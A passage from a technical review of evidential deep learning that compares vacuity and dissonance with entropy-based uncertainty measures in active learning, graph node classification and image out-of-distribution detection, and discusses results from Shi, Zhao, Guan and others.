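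Vacuity and dissonance are reliable only if the network estimates evidence accurately. When Shi and colleagues applied the standard evidential network to their clusters, it assigned low vacuity to the small clusters, even though it had no training data there, and high dissonance to regions with no nearby labelled points that could conflict.

Their remedy is to show the network some unlabelled examples during training and push its evidence for them towards zero. They call these anchor samples. A good anchor is far from the labelled data but has many unlabelled neighbours, so that it represents a neglected region and not a single odd image. For each unlabelled example x they compute

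RS(x) = Σ_unlabelled sim(x, x_n) / Σ_labelled sim(x, x_n)

and keep the examples whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The similarity function works on a compressed version of each input, which for images can come from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them).

The training loss has three parts: the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues on the labelled examples, the total evidence on the anchors multiplied by 0.005, and a standard penalty on large weights multiplied by 0.05. The anchors need no labels. The loss leaves out the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. This probably helps dissonance, because that penalty can make conflicting evidence look like missing evidence.

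### The sampling rule

In each round the program asks for the label of the example that maximises

diss(x) + β · vac(x)

To set the weight β, the program first finds the unlabelled example that is most isolated from the labelled set. It then sets β to one divided by that example's similarity to its nearest labelled neighbour, so β is large if some region is still unexplored. Once β has stopped changing for a few rounds, the program switches to β = max(0, 1 − dT), where T is the current round number and d is a small decay rate.

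In the cat-and-dog program, the car has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0, so it scores β. The look-alike scores 0.98 + 0.02β. The car therefore scores higher than the look-alike when β is above 1 and lower when β is below 1. The similarity function never exceeds 1, so the first formula never sets β below 1, and the second immediately brings it below 1. At β = 1 the two inputs tie, as they do under entropy, so an unweighted sum would lose the distinction the method needs.

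Labeling inputs with high dissonance may not help, though. Labels near a class boundary can help the network locate it, which is why Shi and colleagues look for high-dissonance inputs in later rounds. But dissonance can also be high for inputs that are truly ambiguous, and Mukhoti and colleagues advise skipping those.

### Results on digits, letters and photographs

Shi and colleagues tested their method, ADL (active deep learning), on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and notMNIST (a set of letters in many typefaces), which have ten classes each. They left two to five classes out of the initial training set for the program to discover, and labelled one image per round. They allowed about 300 labels for MNIST and notMNIST and about 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

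The competing methods included random choice, softmax entropy, and the standard evidential network with either entropy or the sum of vacuity and dissonance. They also included BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which picks the example with the highest mutual information between its label and the network's weights, and a prior network, an earlier kind of classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution.

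ADL had the highest accuracy curve on each of the three datasets, and it found images from the missing classes around 20% faster than the other methods. Its lead shrank when no classes were missing, which fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from exploration.

Further tests on MNIST with five classes missing examined each part of the method. Vacuity alone raised accuracy faster at first than dissonance alone, but levelled off at a lower value. Accuracy with entropy was roughly between the two. The combined rule beat all three, as well as versions with fixed weights. Choosing anchors at random worked less well than choosing them by the similarity ratio, and using no anchors was worse still.

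The images are perhaps the most direct evidence that the scores measure what they should. Shi and colleagues show five images with the highest vacuity from the first 30 rounds. Four came from missing classes, and the fifth was a 3 in unusual handwriting. In five images with high dissonance from the last 100 rounds, belief was split between classes such as 4 and 6, or 5, 6 and 8.

These experiments are small. The networks were versions of LeNet, a simple architecture from the 1990s, and the CIFAR-10 plots only reach about 50% accuracy. When choosing two to four images per round, ADL did better than two methods designed for selecting batches, but one of them overtook it at six. The meta-reviewer of Shi and colleagues' paper accepted that vacuity and dissonance were new to active learning and improved it, but found the scale and some of the baselines a little lacking.

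### The objection that these are old measures

The first reviewer of the paper by Shi and colleagues doubted that the method needed subjective logic. The reviewer considered vacuity and dissonance to be essentially epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, for which earlier work on Dirichlet networks already had closed-form formulas. The reviewer suspected that mutual information and expected entropy, calculated from a network trained with the same loss, would produce much the same behaviour.

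In the published paper, Shi and colleagues answer that uncertainty moves from vacuity to dissonance as evidence accumulates, and that evidence makes this shift easy to follow. They argue that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty each capture only one aspect, and that the relationship between them is hard to quantify precisely. The second argument is weak for a Dirichlet network, because epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are functions of the same evidence and add up exactly to entropy, while vacuity and dissonance do not add up to entropy.

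The experiments also don't show whether vacuity and dissonance work better than mutual information and expected entropy. BALD and the prior network differ from ADL in their training as well as their scores, so ADL's lead over them could come from the anchors. A fair test would compare the two pairs of scores on ADL's network. Shi and colleagues tested entropy, vacuity and dissonance separately on that network, but not mutual information and expected entropy.

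The formulas allow at least a comparison on paper. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, the work that introduced prior networks, already contained the necessary result. In the notation used here, *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) gives the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities as

MI = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k − Σ_k p_k [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]

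The first sum, with its minus sign, is total entropy. The second is expected entropy, the average entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers only differences matter, and these are short sums of fractions:

ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 2) + … + 1/n

For a three-class network with no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1, 1) and S is 3:

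- Total entropy: ln 3 = 1.0986
- Expected entropy: ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.8333
- Mutual information: 1.0986 − 0.8333 = 0.2653, or 0.24 after dividing by ln 3

For strong three-way conflict, the parameters are (50, 50, 50) and S is 150:

- Total entropy: ln 3 = 1.0986
- Expected entropy: ψ(151) − ψ(51) = 1/51 + … + 1/150 = 1.0920
- Mutual information: 1.0986 − 1.0920 = 0.0066, or 0.006 after dividing by ln 3

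Mutual information would rank these two inputs correctly, since it is 0.24 for the OOD input and 0.006 for the conflicting one. Zhao and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty cannot distinguish OOD inputs from conflicting predictions because it is low for both. Both values are low if "low" means far below 1, but the first is 40 times the second. Their own theorem also implies that mutual information can distinguish the two cases, because with three classes it stays at 0.24 when there is no evidence but falls towards 0 as conflicting evidence grows.

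The epistemic uncertainty of an input with no evidence depends on the number of classes. It is 0.28 with two classes, 0.16 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred, while vacuity is 1 in each case. A user who expects high epistemic uncertainty to be close to 1 would misread these numbers, but the number of classes doesn't affect rankings within one problem.

### How well each pair matches

The reviewer's case is strongest for vacuity. The review also mentions expected pairwise KL divergence, the average difference between two sets of class probabilities drawn independently from the Dirichlet distribution. Zhao and colleagues derive its value:

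(K − 1) / S

This is vacuity multiplied by (K − 1)/K, a factor that is the same for every input to a given classifier, so the two scores rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. Zhao and colleagues also prove that mutual information cannot exceed this scaled vacuity. Unlike vacuity, mutual information depends slightly on how the evidence is divided among the classes. The clear cat and the look-alike both have a vacuity of 0.02, but mutual information is 0.006 for the cat and 0.007 for the look-alike.

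The match between dissonance and expected entropy is much poorer, as the normalised values show:

| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Mutual information | Dissonance | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.16 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.76 |

With no evidence, dissonance is 0 but expected entropy is 0.76. A flat Dirichlet distribution covers many sets of class probabilities, most of them fairly uncertain, so their average entropy is high even though the network has no evidence that the classes overlap.

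With ten classes, an input with no evidence can even have a higher expected entropy than one with conflicting evidence. Expected entropy is 0.84 with no evidence and 0.45 for a two-way tie with 45 units of evidence for each class. Dissonance is 0 for the first input and 0.90 for the tie, so someone using expected entropy alone to find conflict would choose the wrong input.

This supports the view of Gao and colleagues that dissonance matches neither category. The reviewer could still reply that a user can combine the older measures. An input with low mutual information and high expected entropy usually has conflicting evidence, much like an input with low vacuity and high dissonance. In theory, then, subjective logic adds little to the measurement of missing evidence, but it does add a score for conflict that stays at zero when there is no evidence.

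### Criticism of the entropy-based measures

The older measures have problems too. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that measures of uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them.

Their main example has two classes and a learner that knows nothing, so it considers every probability of the positive class equally plausible. This is the same case as the car given to the cat-and-dog program, with parameters (1, 1). The formulas make 0.28 of the uncertainty epistemic and 0.72 aleatoric, though one would expect all of it to be epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 for a learner that knows more. This learner is sure that the outcome involves no chance, so the probability must be either 0 or 1, but it doesn't know which.

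Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. This conflict is between possible models, whereas dissonance measures conflict between evidence for different classes. If ten networks all assign a picture 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", their mutual information is 0 because their predictions are identical. If five assign 100% to "cat" and the other five assign 100% to "dog", it is 1 bit.

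Only part of this applies to an evidential network. Its Dirichlet parameters are never below 1, so it cannot represent the learner that considers only 0 and 1, which would need parameters close to 0. Of the distributions it can output, the flat one has the highest mutual information, so the ranking problem in the example disappears. However, an input for which the network has no evidence still gets an aleatoric score of 0.72. For the same input, vacuity is 1 and dissonance is 0, which is closer to what Wimmer and colleagues want.

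They also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the data are noisy. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the learner knows, so it is not independent of epistemic uncertainty.

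Some of these problems appeared in their experiments, most of which used sets of ten networks. As training data increased, estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the data had not changed. When they reduced MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed very low. They also trained networks on rectangles and tested them on other polygons, and here the split between the two types of uncertainty depended considerably on the learner. Both types rose with sets of separately trained networks, while almost only epistemic uncertainty rose with a different approximation based on a single network.

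### Later replies

Some of the dispute is about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), which concerns uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner left with only two possible models, which make opposite predictions with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but near zero if it means the number of models still possible. Mutual information follows the first definition, so its behaviour in the main example is a fault only under the second.

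Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) offer a fuller defence in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They argue that researchers should derive measures of uncertainty from a model and a loss function instead of choosing them from a list of desirable properties. The logarithmic loss gives three terms: expected entropy, mutual information, and a "grounding" term for the distance between the average prediction and the true probabilities. Other losses give other measures, including ones based on variance. The derivation explains where mutual information comes from, but doesn't make mutual information a measure of ignorance. Users also can't compute the grounding term without knowing the true probabilities, so a network can have low uncertainty and still be wrong.

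Their experiments also show a problem with the label "aleatoric". A model that could draw only straight boundaries stayed too uncertain on data with a curved boundary, however much data it received. A larger network removed the excess uncertainty, although uncertainty that persists with more data is usually attributed to noise.

Some researchers have changed the measure, and others have kept it for practical reasons. Sale, Hofman and colleagues, who include several of the original critics, calculate uncertainty separately for each class in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks but uses it because it is common and has worked well in active learning and OOD detection. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) cautions that, in active learning,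 BALD is only an estimate of how much uncertainty new labels will remove in the long run, and that its error can be large.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that when mutual information is estimated from a finite set of networks, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible. If the networks are confident and agree closely, total uncertainty is close to zero and most of it has to be aleatoric. They trained networks on seven classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used the other three as OOD inputs. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and the aleatoric score often detected the OOD images better than the epistemic score did. This limit comes from averaging over a few networks, so it doesn't apply to the digamma formula, which averages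 over the whole Dirichlet distribution.

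## Graph data: wrong predictions and unknown classes

Zhao and colleagues compared vacuity and dissonance with the older measures on the same neural network, which the active learning experiments had not done. They used graph data and two tasks: finding wrong predictions and finding inputs from unknown classes.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In Cora, a common test set, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers, the 5,429 links are citations, and each paper belongs to one of seven subjects. Node classification here means predicting each paper's subject from its words, its citations and a few known labels. Zhao and colleagues used 20 labelled papers per subject. A paper that draws equally on two subjects is like the cat-and-dog look-alike, and a paper on a subject with no labelled examples is like the car.

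The paper's graph model builds on the graph convolutional network, in which each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours. This helps when linked nodes usually share a class, as papers that cite each other often do. During training, the network has the words and citations of every paper, including those it will later classify, but not the labels of those papers. With images, by contrast, unfamiliar inputs normally arrive after training.

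### An evidential network with a graph kernel

The network uses ReLU to output evidence for every node. Its basic loss, L_sq, is the squared error of Sensoy and colleagues without the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Zhao and colleagues add two terms:

L = L_sq + λ₁ · KL[ D(p | α) ‖ D(p | α̂) ] + λ₂ · KL[ P ‖ P_teacher ]

The last term pulls the network's class probabilities P towards those of a teacher network, an ordinary softmax graph network trained first. This term mainly improves accuracy.

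The middle term pulls the evidence towards an estimate that comes from the graph alone. Each labelled node counts as evidence for its own class, and a function called a kernel makes the amount shrink with distance:

ê_k = Σ g(d), summed over the labelled nodes of class k

g(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path to the labelled node, and α̂_k is ê_k + 1. With σ set to 1, as in the experiments, a labelled node contributes 0.242 units of evidence at a distance of one link, 0.054 at two and 0.004 at three. In a problem with four known classes, the kernel gives:

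| Labelled nodes nearby | Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, three links away | (0.004, 0, 0, 0) | 0.999 | 0 |
| One, one link away | (0.242, 0, 0, 0) | 0.94 | 0 |
| Two from different classes, each one link away | (0.242, 0.242, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Zhao and colleagues prove that if one node is at least as far as another from every labelled node, its vacuity under the kernel is at least as high. The proof covers the kernel's estimate, which the trained network only approximates. The kernel also ignores a node's own features, so it gives more evidence to a paper on an unknown subject that cites several labelled papers than to a typical paper on a known subject with no labelled papers nearby.

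These estimates are close to total ignorance at almost every node. With four classes, a node needs 17 labelled neighbours before its vacuity drops below 0.5, and the whole graph has only 80 labelled nodes. Zhao and colleagues also want to use the kernel to train the network to predict high dissonance near class boundaries, but vacuity this high leaves little room for dissonance. The ranking of the nodes is probably more informative than the values.

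The kernel's weight λ₁ is 0.1 in the experiments on unknown classes and 0.001 in those on wrong predictions. The main results for vacuity and for dissonance therefore come from networks trained with different values of λ₁.

At test time, the network repeats each prediction 100 times with random units switched off (dropout). The variation between runs gives the mutual information, here between the label and the network's weights.

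### Finding wrong predictions

The experiments used six graphs. In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed the nodes are papers and the links are citations. In Amazon Photo and Amazon Computer the nodes are products, and a link joins two that customers often buy together. In Coauthor Physics the nodes are researchers, and a link joins two who have written a paper together. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, in percent. The first three scores come from the full model and the last from an ordinary softmax graph network.

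| Dataset | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy | Entropy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.6 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Citeseer | 65.4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Pubmed | 64.1 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 66.0 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| Amazon Computer | 65.0 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Coauthor Physics | 80.2 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Dissonance is the best score on all six datasets. On Cora, it beats the same model's entropy by 4.7 points, but the ordinary network's entropy by only 2.8. The 2.8-point gain matters more to someone deciding whether to switch to an evidential network. The Pubmed figure is less certain than the others because a second set of results for the same model gives 69.9. A prior network reached 72.7 on Pubmed with expected entropy.

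Dissonance predicts errors better than entropy does, probably because errors cluster where two classes compete. When two classes have strong, equal evidence, dissonance is near its maximum, but entropy in a seven-class problem is only about 0.36 of its maximum. Entropy also rises with vacuity, which predicts errors poorly. Dissonance's lead over the same model's entropy is smallest on Pubmed, which has three classes, and largest on Amazon Photo, which has eight.

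The kernel doesn't help here. Dissonance scores 82.5 on Cora without it, and an evidential graph network with no kernel, teacher or dropout still reaches 81.5.

Entropy may be too weak a baseline, though. Zhao and colleagues did not include the highest class probability, which is the simplest score for detecting errors. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked 14 methods by how well they detected errors on graphs. An ordinary network had an average rank of 5.4 with its highest class probability and 9.9 with its entropy, where 1 is best. Dissonance could therefore beat entropy by a few points and still be no better than the highest class probability, which every classifier already provides.

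AUROC for this task is also hard to compare between models, because each model makes different errors. On Amazon Photo, adding the teacher raised accuracy from 81.0% to 92.3% but lowered the AUROC of dissonance from 93.6 to 89.3, presumably because the better classifier made fewer easy mistakes and the remaining ones were harder to detect. Comparing scores on the same model avoids this problem, and dissonance has the highest AUROC in those comparisons too.

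### Finding unknown classes

For the second task, Zhao and colleagues withheld whole classes. On Cora, they trained on labels from four subjects and treated papers on the other three as OOD. These OOD papers stayed in the graph without labels. On the other graphs, they kept two to five classes, again with 20 labels per class. OOD nodes made up 38% to 55% of the test nodes.

| Dataset | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy | Entropy, ordinary network |
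|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.6 | 75.5 | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| Citeseer | 84.8 | 55.2 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| Pubmed | 74.6 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| Amazon Photo | 93.4 | 76.4 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| Amazon Computer | 82.3 | 76.6 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| Coauthor Physics | 91.3 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 89.1 |

Vacuity is the best score on every graph. It beats the same model's entropy by 10.8 points on Citeseer but by less than 3 on the other five graphs.

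The AUROC of dissonance is above 50 on all six graphs and reaches 87.6 on Coauthor Physics, so OOD nodes usually have more conflicting evidence than familiar nodes do. This doesn't fit the theory. Zhao and colleagues' theorem assumes that an OOD node has no evidence, so its dissonance is 0. If real OOD nodes were like this, no familiar node could have lower dissonance, and the AUROC would be at most 50.

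This is possible because most familiar nodes are clear cases, with little of either kind of uncertainty. Suppose that in a four-class problem a familiar node has evidence (30, 1, 0, 0) and an OOD node has (2, 2, 0, 0). The familiar node has a vacuity of 0.11 and a dissonance of 0.06, while the OOD node scores 0.5 on both. Its scores are higher because its evidence is weak and split between two known classes. Such weak evidence seems more realistic than none, since a paper on an unknown subject still shares vocabulary and citations with papers on known ones.

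Zhao and colleagues write that their experiments confirm that OOD inputs have high vacuity and low dissonance, and that conflicting inputs have the reverse. The results support a weaker claim, that vacuity ranks OOD nodes above familiar nodes better than dissonance does. Most of the familiar nodes are clear cases, so the test provides little evidence about whether the two scores can distinguish an OOD node from an ambiguous familiar one. The paper doesn't include a direct test of this, which would use OOD nodes as positives and only misclassified or borderline familiar nodes as negatives.

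Mutual information did worse than vacuity on every graph, and its AUROC on Amazon Photo was 32.2, well below chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that mutual information may carry less information about OOD nodes because it is always smaller than vacuity. This explanation is weak because the size of a score does not affect its AUROC.

Their other, better explanation is that the network trains on the features of unlabelled nodes, including the OOD ones, so its predictions for them may vary little between dropout runs. They checked this on MNIST with 50 labelled digits. With ordinary supervised training, average mutual information was 0.140 for digits and 0.249 for clothing images. When they added unlabelled images to the training data, half of them clothing, the average was lower for clothing than for digits with all three training methods they tried. With one, the averages were 0.116 for digits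 and 0.049 for clothing.

### How much depends on the kernel

Removing the kernel while keeping the teacher and dropout gives these AUROC values for OOD detection:

| Dataset | Vacuity with kernel | Vacuity without | Dissonance without | Entropy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.6 | 84.5 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| Citeseer | 84.8 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 69.3 |
| Pubmed | 74.6 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Amazon Photo | 93.4 | 64.0 | 77.5 | 79.8 |
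| Amazon Computer | 82.3 | 53.7 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 91.3 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Without the kernel, vacuity does almost 30 points worse at detecting unknown products on the two Amazon graphs, and ends up below both dissonance and entropy. With the teacher and dropout removed as well, vacuity also falls below dissonance on Cora (75.0 against 78.2).

The formula for vacuity is the same in every column, so the difference comes from training. The loss on labelled nodes rewards evidence for the right class but doesn't penalize evidence elsewhere. The kernel lowers evidence with distance from the labelled nodes, and nodes of an unlabelled class tend to lie further away. In the full model, vacuity therefore partly measures distance in the graph. The two graphs where vacuity collapses are also the densest, with over 30 links per node compared with 4 in Cora, though the experiments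 do not test whether density is the cause.

The kernel lowers dissonance's AUROC for OOD nodes on four of the six graphs, as the theory predicts. On Cora, for example, the AUROC falls from 81.2 to 75.5. It rises on Amazon Computer and Coauthor Physics.

### Tests by later researchers

Later tests of the kernel method gave less favourable results. In *Graph Posterior Network*, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own model, which estimates how common a node's features are within each class and then spreads the resulting evidence along the links. They measured epistemic uncertainty by total evidence, which gives the same ranking of nodes as vacuity, and aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities.

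With whole classes withheld, the kernel method's total evidence scored 69.1 on Amazon Photo and its entropy scored 73.7. Zhao and colleagues report 93.4 for vacuity on the same dataset. On CoraML, a relative of Cora, total evidence and entropy were almost equal at about 82. On OGBN-Arxiv, a much larger graph of research papers, total evidence scored higher, 72.4 against 68.8. Stadler and colleagues labelled 5% of the nodes instead of 20 per class, which may explain some of the gap on Amazon Photo, but vacuity's advantage over entropy did not appear in all their tests.

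Another experiment replaced the features of some nodes with random noise to test whether the scores could detect the change. With large Gaussian noise on CoraML, the kernel method's total evidence had an AUROC of 1.4%, meaning that the corrupted nodes almost always received more evidence than the clean ones. The kernel does not help here because it depends only on links and labels.

Yu and colleagues, including Feng Chen, a co-author of the original method, repeated the OOD test on eight graphs with five choices of withheld classes. The kernel method had the third-best average rank of the 14 methods, 5.8. It was nearly always first or second on Citeseer, in the middle on the Amazon graphs and last on Coauthor CS, a graph of computer scientists. A plain evidential graph network had an average rank of 9.5. Averaging its vacuity over neighbouring nodes, a much simpler use of the graph than the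 kernel, improved this to 4.9, slightly better than the kernel method.

The order was reversed for detecting errors, with the plain evidential network ranking 4.3 and the kernel method 12.6. Yu and colleagues used the highest expected probability as the score for this task, so the result isn't evidence against dissonance. It suggests that a kernel strong enough to help with unknown classes can make the class probabilities less informative about errors, which may be why Zhao and colleagues used a much smaller weight for error detection.

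The choice of graph seems to matter as much as the choice of score. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the best type of uncertainty for detecting OOD nodes depends heavily on the dataset. For its strongest model, epistemic uncertainty worked best on the smaller graphs where linked nodes often differ in class, and aleatoric uncertainty worked best on the larger ones. On PubMed, *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 60.7 for the kernel method's entropy and 50.7, almost chance, for its mutual information. Zhao and colleagues obtained 72.2 and 59.2, respectively.

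Meneghini and colleagues also object to the test itself. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the network learns more about the process that produced the data, but a score can be good at finding withheld classes even if it doesn't shrink in this way. This objection bears more on whether vacuity should be called epistemic uncertainty than on whether it is useful. A user who only wants to find unknown classes can still judge a score by how well it finds them.

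### EviNet

In *EVINET*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use dissonance to detect wrong predictions and vacuity to detect unknown classes. They mainly criticize earlier evidential networks for always setting the prior weight to the number of classes K, which they argue can make a network overconfident. EviNet instead learns a separate weight W for each node.

The calculation has five steps:

1. A graph network represents each node by a list of Beta distributions, which are Dirichlet distributions for two outcomes. This representation, called a Beta embedding, comes from work on logical reasoning and allows operations such as "or" and "not".
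2. A learned "or" operation combines the labelled nodes of each class into a class embedding.
3. For each class, EviNet attaches the class embedding to every node's own embedding. A separate graph network for that class then processes the graph with these features and outputs each node's evidence for the class.
4. To represent unknown classes, EviNet combines all the known classes with "or" and applies "not", which replaces each Beta parameter by its reciprocal. Another graph network uses the result to compute W for each node.
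5. The sum S is the total evidence plus W, and vacuity is W / S. Belief masses and dissonance follow as usual.

EviNet uses the original dissonance formula of Jøsang and colleagues, including the balance between pairs of classes, but its belief masses are different because S contains a learned weight W in place of K. For the cat-and-dog look-alike, replacing the usual 2 with a learned weight of 98 would lower dissonance from 0.98 to 0.5 and raise vacuity from 0.02 to 0.5, even though the evidence is the same. Dissonance and vacuity still cannot add up to more than 1, but their values from EviNet are not directly comparable with those from an ordinary evidential network.

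Training alternates between two phases. The first moves each labelled node's embedding towards its own class and away from the others. The second trains the evidence and W with a cross-entropy loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For a labelled node the network already classifies well, this loss is lower when W is small. Training includes no nodes from unknown classes, so a large W for those nodes has to come from how the network generalises.

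Guan and colleagues compared EviNet with nine other methods on five graphs, using 10% of the nodes for training and withholding two to four classes. Five of the other methods were designed for OOD detection, two for error detection, and two (the kernel method and Graph Posterior Network) for both.

For errors, they mainly report AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. To compute it, one accepts predictions in order from most to least certain, records the error rate among those accepted so far, and averages these rates. Lower values are better, and the table shows them multiplied by 1,000.

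| Dataset | AURC, EviNet | AURC, best other method | OOD AUROC, EviNet | OOD AUROC, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 6.99 | 10.78 | 98.50 | 98.20 |
| Amazon Computer | 31.42 | 50.65 | 95.01 | 91.20 |
| Coauthor CS | 8.53 | 11.65 | 98.53 | 96.96 |
| Coauthor Physics | 1.66 | 2.11 | 99.18 | 98.04 |
| Wiki-CS | 49.27 | 56.93 | 86.95 | 84.73 |

EviNet scores best on both measures on every dataset, although its lead in OOD detection on Amazon Photo is smaller than the variation between runs. On Amazon Computer, an EviNet threshold that accepts 95% of nodes from known classes also accepts 22% of nodes from unknown classes, compared with 34% for the next-best method.

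The comparison with the kernel method may not be fair. Guan and colleagues used aleatoric uncertainty to detect that method's errors, but Zhao and colleagues had found that dissonance worked better than aleatoric uncertainty on all six of their graphs (82.4 against 75.3 on Cora, for example).

Guan and colleagues also used the validation AUROC for OOD detection to choose the final models. This requires examples of the unknown classes, which a real user would not have. When they chose models by accuracy alone on Amazon Photo, EviNet's OOD AUROC fell only from 98.50 to 98.39, so this selection method probably did not create its lead.

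The same check raises a question about the error results. EviNet still had the lowest AURC, 7.77, but its AUROC for errors was only 78.96, while the kernel method reached 87.33. Guan and colleagues reply that AUROC can mislead because each model has its own set of errors, which is a fair point about comparisons between models. It doesn't explain how both numbers can be true of EviNet. For an error rate r and an AUROC of A, written as a fraction, AURC before multiplying by 1,000 must be at least

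r(1 − r)(1 − A) + r²/2

This is the average, over all thresholds, of accepted errors divided by all predictions. AURC divides by accepted predictions only, so it cannot be smaller than this average. EviNet's accuracy was 94.74%, so r is 0.0526 and the minimum AURC is about 11.9 on the table's scale. The reported AURC of 7.77 is well below that. The two figures may come from different scores or different sets of nodes, but until someone explains the gap, the evidence that EviNet's dissonance detects errors unusually well is doubtful.

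The ablations, all on Amazon Photo, show which parts matter for the reported results:

| Version | AURC | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One graph network that outputs evidence directly | 11.56 | 91.12 |
| Beta embeddings, fixed prior weight | 8.50 | 90.90 |
| Beta embeddings, learned prior weight | 9.10 | 95.59 |
| Beta embeddings, class-specific graph networks, fixed prior weight | 7.07 | 97.35 |
| Full EviNet | 6.99 | 98.50 |

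The class-specific graph networks help most. Adding them to the Beta embeddings raises OOD AUROC by 6.5 points, while learning the prior weight raises it by 4.7. With those networks in place, learning the weight adds only 1.2 points, so a fixed weight seems to be a smaller problem than Guan and colleagues' argument implies. However, separate networks for every class are slow to train. On OGBN-Arxiv, one pass through the training data took 5 seconds, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 seconds for the simpler methods and 21 seconds for the kernel method.

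The simplest version has no kernel, yet its vacuity scores 91.1 on Amazon Photo, where the network of Zhao and colleagues scored 64.0 without one. The two experiments used different loss functions, and Guan and colleagues used more labels, so either could explain the gap. In every version, Guan and colleagues use dissonance to detect errors and vacuity to detect unknown classes. They do not report entropy for the same network, or dissonance as a score for unknown classes, so the ablations show how to train a better evidential network but not whether dissonance and vacuity are the best scores to compute from it.

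## Images: class boundaries and unfamiliar pictures

A graph network trains on the features of its unfamiliar nodes, but an image classifier usually has no pictures of the classes it will later have to reject. The standard evidential loss also does little to lower the evidence the classifier assigns to inputs far from the training data. Researchers have therefore added substitute OOD images to the training set, first real photographs and later artificial images, and trained the network to give them high vacuity.

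### Training with real photographs

*Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* trains for vacuity and dissonance together. Its loss is

L = L_sq − λ₁ · vac(OOD images) − λ₂ · diss(boundary images)

L_sq is the squared-error loss from Sensoy and colleagues. The other two terms average vacuity or dissonance over chosen sets of images and are subtracted, so higher values lower the loss. Both weights were 0.01.

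In the main experiment, the familiar classes were five from CIFAR-10: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. Ships and trucks served as OOD images during training, and dogs, frogs and horses as OOD images in the test. The boundary images came from the familiar classes, in four steps:

1. Compare each training image with all the others, using the cosine similarity of their raw pixels.
2. Treat the labels of its ten most similar images as ten units of evidence.
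3. Compute the dissonance of that evidence.
4. Keep the 500 images with the highest dissonance.

With five classes, ten units of evidence give S = 15 and a vacuity of 1/3, so dissonance cannot exceed 2/3. An image reaches this maximum if its ten neighbours are split evenly between two classes or among all five. Raw pixels mostly record colour and layout, so some of the 500 images may simply have a common background. The boundary images also keep their single labels in L_sq, which favours evidence for one class, while the dissonance term favours an even split.

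The effect of each term is clearer in a test on artificial data, with three clusters of points in a plane and two small OOD clusters at the bottom left and bottom right. The dissonance term increased dissonance between the three classes. The vacuity term increased vacuity across the whole bottom of the plane, but not at the top or sides, where there were no OOD examples.

On CIFAR-10, adding the vacuity term made predictions on the unfamiliar images (dogs, frogs and horses) much higher in entropy than those of the ordinary evidential network. The dissonance term alone made little difference, and the two terms together gave the highest entropy. This is weak evidence that dissonance training helps with OOD detection. Conflicting evidence also raises entropy, so the increase may not reflect missing evidence. The comparison also covers only unfamiliar images, so a network that became less certain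 about every image would have done well too. The paper leaves the unstable performance of training with several kinds of uncertainty to future work.

### Training with generated images

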